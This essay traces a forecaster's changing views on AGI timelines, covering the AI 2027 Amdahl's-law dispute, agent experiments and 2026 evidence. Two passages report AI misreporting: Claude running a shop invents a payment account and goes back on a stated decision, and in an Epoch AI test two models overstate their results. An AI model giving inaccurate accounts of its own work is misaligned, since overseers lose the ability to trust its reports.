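Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the 20% chance of a tenfold speedup in research labour by January 2027. He thought laboratories could reach it just by scaling up existing methods. He asked Newman to imagine nearly free junior engineers who worked day and night at ten times the normal speed, where a company could train one and make as many copies as it liked.

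Newman had sometimes found that managing junior engineers took longer than doing the job himself. He didn't think any team he had led as sole technical lead had been more than about five times as productive as he was alone. A tenfold speedup would mean automating at least 90% of what researchers do, and he expected the last part of that work to require taste and unwritten knowledge. He suspected that a surprising amount of work was "AGI complete", meaning that only something close to full AGI could do it at a human level. He said that if AI still far from AGI produced the tenfold speedup, his picture of the world would be "very confused" and he would probably shorten his timelines.

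Greenblatt also pointed out that researchers can change what they work on. If AI made one of two equally good lines of research 30 times faster but didn't help with the other, they could drop the slower one. Newman agreed that this would have some effect. Such switching is a general problem for using Amdahl's law this way, because the formula assumes that the mix of work stays fixed.

### The AI 2027 model

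The same argument came up again in April 2025, when *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI agents might take over research at a fictional company and lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. According to a reply quoted in *Comments on AI 2027*, 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for a superhuman coder, a much earlier milestone than superintelligence. The forecasters' medians for that coder were later than the title year, at 2028, 2030 and 2033.

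Newman considered AI 2027 the best-researched argument for short timelines, though his own were "substantially longer". In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), he examined the model behind its dates. For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long researchers would need without AI help or additional computing power, then how much AI would shorten that time. The model starts from an AI that matches the best human coders on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

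| Stage | Median time without AI help | AI speedup at the start of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| To a superhuman coder, better than a company's best engineer at any coding task | 30–75 months | 1.05–1.6 times |
| To a superhuman AI researcher, able to do the best researcher's job faster and cheaply | 3.4 years | 5 times |
| To a superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best person | 19 years | 25 times |
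| To superintelligence, much better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 times |

The speedup reaches 2,000 times at superintelligence. (Eli Lifland, a co-author, pointed out that the first row does include recent growth in computing power.) The last three stages add up to about 117 years, though Newman warned that adding medians is sloppy. Dividing each stage by the speedup at its start reduces the total to about 22 months, and the wait is even shorter because the speedup grows during each stage.

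Newman admired the work but thought it relied on too many guesses, each depending on others, to be strong evidence for any particular year. He also thought its speedup estimates didn't account for bottlenecks. Developing a model involves cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs, checking safety and getting judgements from experts in fields such as law, and some of this would be harder to automate than the rest. By Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speedup is impossible if even one hour in a 2,000-hour working year goes no faster. In Newman's experience, this limit often becomes a problem at speedups as small as twofold.

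AI 2027 had anticipated part of this, arguing that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the rate of progress even if the experiments took just as long to run. Newman answered that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that would probably come late, and that other bottlenecks might be harder to work around. He also objected that its model relied on benchmarks of tidy software tasks, and argued from Hofstadter's law that such a complicated project would take longer than planned.

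### Replies and a retraction

One of the authors replied that the analysis "stands firm" and already took bottlenecks into account, though they were very uncertain. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, with AI little or no better than people at ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so AI can make the research as a whole at most 100 times faster.

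Greenblatt replied that a superhuman AI researcher in this model also runs 30 times faster than a person. Even if it were only as good as people at the ten activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, and the limit would rise to 3,000. Newman had been imagining an AI that was incompetent at some activities, where speed might not help, but Greenblatt pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher was defined as matching the best people at essentially everything the work required.

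Newman had taken the term to cover only what people with the job title "AI researcher" do. He admitted the mistake in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's Law would limit progress after each milestone. The remaining disagreement was partly about computing power. Greenblatt thought that much better judgement might make the same amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful for experiments. Newman still found the very large speedups hard to believe but acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong.

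Newman was right to withdraw the objection, and he replaced it with a better one. Lifland had argued that coding jobs lasting months are full of vague intermediate steps that are hard to grade, so AI would not master them much earlier than other fuzzy work. Newman took this to mean that even the superhuman coder would have to be close to an AGI. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at nearly everything, a laboratory has to build something close to AGI before it has such a researcher to help. That makes the first stages look harder, and the huge speedups only come after them. His two main uncertainties were now how fast AI would improve at messy tasks and whether the speedups were possible while supplies of computing power, human-made data and expert help stayed fairly fixed.

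One of the AI 2027 forecasters said that his median for AGI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years, so applying Hofstadter's law and expecting extra delay would only have made him more wrong. Newman accepted this as evidence against his view. He still suspected that recent progress had also revealed how much further there was to go, but admitted that this was only an intuition. The critic titotal later pointed out mistakes in the forecasters' model. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the main correction would have pushed back the median for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

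That is a small change compared with the gap between the scenario's three years and the Epoch researchers' 30. Without AI's help or more computing power, superintelligence would be more than a century away by the model's median estimates, so the model's short timeline depends on speedups far larger than the 1.03 to 1.3 times that the forecasters estimated for early 2025. When Newman launched Second Thoughts in April, he admitted that he could not reconcile the three-year and 30-year forecasts. The disagreement is larger than the difference in years, since the 30 years were for human-level AI, which should be easier to build than superintelligence.

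## August 2025 to December 2026: GPT-5, coding agents and a test of the forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Newman published two posts that month, both mainly about what AI still lacked. The first was a numbered list of thoughts about the route to AGI, nearly all of which he had drafted before the release. He began by admitting that he didn't know why current AI fell short of AGI. He considered memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as possible missing pieces, but he could argue against each. For example, ChatGPT already had a kind of memory.

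### Learning on the job

Much of the list concerns sample-efficient learning, which means picking up an idea or skill from a few examples. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, whereas Waymo's cars had driven for millions of hours and were still working up to driving on motorways and in snow. Newman thought continuous learning was closely related, because people learn during a project without reading trillions of words. New employees struggle on their first day because they don't know where anything is or whom to ask, and Newman wrote that current models do all their work in their first hour on the job.

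He also returned to the drawback of trial-and-error training, in which each attempt yields little more than a verdict of success or failure. Newman thought that was tolerable for tasks lasting minutes but far too slow for projects lasting a month. (The month is a person's time, however. An AI might finish much sooner, and a laboratory can run many attempts at once.)

Splitting the project into short pieces can also prevent learning, as Newman explained in a passage he reused in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. A programmer who finishes one piece understands the whole problem slightly better, and 20 small insights may eventually lead to a new approach. Separate agents that each do one piece and then lose their memories can't build up those insights.

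On LessWrong, a commenter objected that Newman had claimed large differences in kind between language models and people without supporting the claim. The commenter thought the evidence better fitted differences of degree, which were shrinking, and gave the example that models could already learn continuously, though even the best methods worked poorly. Newman agreed that he had not supported his claims and called the list a "vibes piece". He still suspected that some of the improvement would not close the gap with people, and compared it to climbing a ladder to get closer to the moon.

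If the differences are only of degree, a forecaster can extend the existing trends, but if they are differences in kind, the trends may stall until somebody invents a new method. The commenter also expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people, in which case the automated researchers could work on learning efficiency themselves. Newman had a different intuition but no real answer to this.

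### Agents in the real world

Newman's second August post, in Second Thoughts, was about agents. Anthropic had let Claude 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for a month. Claude quickly found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk, but it also invented a Venmo account for customers to pay into and sold items at a loss without checking their cost. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claude announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

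Claude 3.7 was six months old by then, so Newman also looked at AI Village, a project in which several leading models pursue a set goal in public. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to open a merchandise shop, but most of the software bugs it reported were its own misclicks, and the organisers had to step in after two weeks. GPT-5 had a week to complete as many games as possible. It played Minesweeper about as well as random guessing, and spent one and a half of its five short working days trying to share a spreadsheet of the scores.

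Newman then reviewed the four abilities he had said in 2024 that agents would need. He saw no fundamental advance in memory, although GPT-5's 400,000-token context window was about three times the size of GPT-4 Turbo's. Reasoning models were arguably an advance in both exploration and robust reasoning. Creative insight was hard to assess, but a lack of it did not explain the blazer. The models were also bad at setting priorities, a weakness missing from his list because earlier models had been too weak for him to notice it.

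Newman did not think progress had stalled. GPT-5 solved 65% of the real coding problems in the SWE-bench Verified test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023. But agents that could flexibly pursue long-term goals in the world seemed farther off to him than they had in April 2024, and he thought robust real-world capability was "still years away".

Poor visual perception partly explains some of these failures. METR (2026) reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks, partly because of poor perception. GPT-5 apparently could not see the Minesweeper board properly. Newman expected developers to fix such problems, and was more troubled that GPT-5 had kept playing. The discount codes are better evidence for his argument, since Claude needed only to remember a decision it had made in writing.

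### Projects of 100 person-years

That autumn Newman restated his belief that fully automating software engineering was years away, and this time he gave dates. He argued in Second Thoughts that large projects require skills that small ones don't teach. He and two friends wrote the first version of Writely in about four months, or one person-year. They fixed problems as they arose and could keep the whole system in their heads. Scalyr took ten years, or roughly 100 person-years, and its team grew to dozens of engineers. Newman had to learn to read a month's fault reports and find a single change that would eliminate a category of faults. When the company's largest customer left, he and his colleagues spent months choosing a new strategy and years carrying it out. He didn't think he could have done any of this in 2005.

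He therefore put the threshold for full automation at projects of 100 person-years. AI could then do two-hour tasks about half the time. With 2,000 hours in a working year, the number of doublings still needed was

$$\log_2\frac{100\times 2000}{2}\approx 16.6$$

Newman rounded this to 16. METR had found that time horizons doubled every seven months, which put the threshold at about the beginning of 2035. He added a few years to get from 50% success to full competence, which gave the late 2030s. A doubling time of four months, for which METR had preliminary evidence, gave the early 2030s without adjustments for real-world conditions. He warned against taking any of these dates too seriously, because they rested on "the slender reed of a single graph".

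OpenAI had just announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Newman said the goal was plainly inconsistent with the trend and would require a major breakthrough.

His dates depend heavily on where he set the threshold. A reader who worked on language models replied that research projects in the field typically last three or four months and rarely more than nine. The reader expected AI to be able to handle projects for two or three researchers over three to six months by 2028. That is about one person-year of work, or ten doublings from two hours. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that level around the start of 2029, though only with a 50% success rate. Newman's threshold may be right for software engineering as a whole but too high for the part that matters most to an AI laboratory.

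One can also argue that many large projects are collections of two-week tasks, which manager AIs could assign to other AIs while keeping good records. Newman's account of Scalyr is a good reason to doubt this, but it is one engineer's experience of how people learn to run large projects.

### Teams that build their own tools

In *Hyperproductivity*, published on 19 November 2025, Newman (2025) described programmers whose experience seemed to contradict him. They let AI agents do nearly all the direct work, spent their own time improving the agents' tools, and used those tools to build better ones. Newman knew of at least three teams working this way, including one at Microsoft under Sam Schillace, his Writely co-founder.

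The entrepreneur Jesse Vincent had written a set of instructions called Superpowers for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Following them, the agent first asks questions about the task, proposes a design in short instalments, writes a detailed plan, and carries it out a few steps at a time while checking its work. It writes tests before the program. When Vincent adds a new skill, the agent finds a task that it fails without the skill, then checks that it succeeds when using the skill. Liu Xiaopai, a programmer in Beijing who worked mostly alone, reported clearing over $1 million a year from one or two dozen products. He had Claude work while he slept, generating 10,000 possible web addresses for a new product and checking which were available.

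These methods get around part of the problem Newman had described in August. The model itself still doesn't permanently learn anything, but an agent can use a written skill again the next time it needs it. Paul Payne, an engineer on the Microsoft team, thought tools like this would replace him as a programmer within "months, not years".

Newman wrote that his confidence was "shaken, but not yet broken", and gave several reasons for caution. As far as he knew, the teams were all working on new, small projects, while most programmers maintain large old ones. The biggest project the Microsoft team had reported was its own toolkit. An agent that reviews its own work may catch obvious errors but miss subtle mistakes or lapses of judgement. The teams chose tasks that suited their tools, and their members were exceptional to begin with. Many of them found the work exhausting, and some were spending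 thousands of dollars a day on it.

All this evidence came from enthusiasts describing their own productivity, and nobody had measured what they would have produced without the tools. Newman said the signs that the approach was spreading would be many more such teams, ready-made frameworks in place of homemade ones, large-scale uses, and perhaps use outside software. He thought the most important place to watch was inside the AI laboratories.

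Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a few days later. *November Inflection (2026)*, by a programmer with almost four decades of experience, describes November 2025 as a turning point and says the writer last wrote code by hand in late 2025. It quotes the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who thought the models had crossed an invisible line and could now solve many much harder problems. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, however, much of the improvement between April and December came from harnesses, software such as Claude Code that lets a model use tools and check results.

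In 2023 Newman expected workarounds of this sort to fail on messy problems. Kokotajlo thought a few years of tinkering might make them good enough, and for much of programming he was right. By November 2026 an AI research laboratory called Prime Radiant was behind at least one of the homemade toolkits, Superpowers (Willison, 2026).

### Newman in 2026

Newman began coding with Claude over the December 2025 holidays. By the time he gave his Cognitive Revolution interview in the spring, he was working on about 15 projects in the evenings and on weekends. One sorts his incoming messages by urgency, using a page of rules he has built up one exception at a time. He almost never had to abandon an agent's work and start again. But these were small new projects, the kind he had always said would suit AI best.

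The interviewer asked Newman how he would now handle the job he did after selling Scalyr, replacing the data engine under a large company's main product. Newman said he still wouldn't let agents write the new engine without close supervision, though he wondered whether that would change within a year or two. But he would have used them to investigate the old system. His team had struggled to estimate the running costs because nobody fully understood that system, and he imagined having agents answer 100 questions about it, since a wrong answer could not bring the product down.

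His view was "the models are amazing, we're still far from AGI". He now loosely defined AGI as a system with the full depth and range of human ability. He valued the ability to find and exploit security flaws, which Anthropic's new Mythos model had, at perhaps 300 points out of 50,000. But he found it increasingly hard to give good examples of what was missing, which made him worry that he was wrong. He added that being "quite a ways" from AGI might now mean only about five years, or roughly 2031.

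That remark contains the only known new date for AGI that Newman gave in 2026. It is too casual to treat as a median. It also doesn't show that he pushed his forecast back from 2028, because 2028 was the earliest date he considered plausible, and in the interview he said it was getting harder to rule out a takeoff driven by AI improving itself.

Newman didn't know which skills went into improving a model, so he couldn't tell whether AI was a year from automating that work or much further away. He was also unsure whether superhuman coding and mathematics would carry over to marketing, strategy or teaching, and whether a superintelligence would quickly solve robotics. Self-driving cars had been his favourite example of a technology that kept proving further off than it looked. Waymo's cars still didn't carry the public in snow, but he now said that he would much rather have Waymo drive than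 drive himself.

### The signs from January 2025

The signs Newman listed in his January 2025 essay can now be compared with nearly two years of events. In the essay he quoted a joke that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, before it could plan a weekend trip. By Newman's account, GPT-5 could put together a personal itinerary for Paris in August 2025, so the trip came first if an itinerary counts as planning one. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis followed in November 2026. The proof goes well beyond the publishable theorems he had asked of an AI mathematician in 2023. It also makes it hard to argue that AI lacks creative insight, at least where people can check the result.

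Time horizons have grown faster than the trend Newman used. *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, although it forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If growth continued at tenfold a year from there, the horizon would reach Newman's 100 person-years around mid-2030.

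At 80% success, the standard he proposed in 2023, the same model's time horizon was only 27 minutes, no better than that of older models. On the simplified curve given earlier, those two figures imply a horizon of about seven minutes at 90%. The reliability gap was therefore still very large, at least in late 2025.

METR's method was also nearing its limits. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, there were already relatively few that the newest models couldn't do. METR (2026) also pointed out that most months-long human work involves collaboration, which its tasks leave out, so it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job. The method also can't easily measure very high reliability. If 2% of the tasks are faulty, no model can score above 98%, so every model's measured 99% horizon is zero.

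The evidence on AI research has changed most. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That share is a poor guide to the overall speedup, because AI also helps with much of the remaining work. If AI did the 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would be only 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

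In the AI 2027 dispute, Newman had predicted that AI would probably be late in learning to choose experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability in October 2026 with *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended research tasks in which the model designs the experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. That counts against his prediction, although inventing a method is a harder test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published the same month, Epoch AI reported asking two models to match a recent human training method they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

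Outside the laboratories, AI's gains in coding have led to smaller gains in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, a 180% gain in coding would raise releases by roughly 30% if coding were a little over a third of the work of a release.

How well AI copes with messy work is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded in July, describes AI managers running a real café and shop, handling staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Its presenter still considered the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

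| Sign | Evidence by December 2026 | Path it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Fast |
| Longer tasks | 50% horizon growing about tenfold a year, but a much shorter one at 80% | Fast, except for reliability |
| Wide use of agents | Established in programming; in spring 2026 Newman still didn't let agents answer his email | Fast in software, unclear elsewhere |
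| Work without clear answers | Ahead of experts at choosing experiments, far behind at inventing a training method | Mixed |
| Continuous learning | Mostly notes and skills stored outside the model | Slow, eased by workarounds |
| Share of AI research | 26% at Anthropic, by its own estimate | Fast |

Newman had said that on a fast path, nearly all of his signs should show major progress in 2026. There has clearly been major progress in reasoning, long tasks and AI research, but not in continuous learning. The slow scenario has been less accurate, since it described AI as struggling with any task that takes a person more than a few hours.

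The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, shortened its forecasts in November 2026 in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. All the update's authors thought AI would probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Newman had thought AGI very unlikely before the end of 2028, so the two forecasts are unlikely to both be right unless physical work delays AGI. In January 2026 METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Newman's 2023 forecast about remote jobs, which don't require physical work, runs until November 2027.
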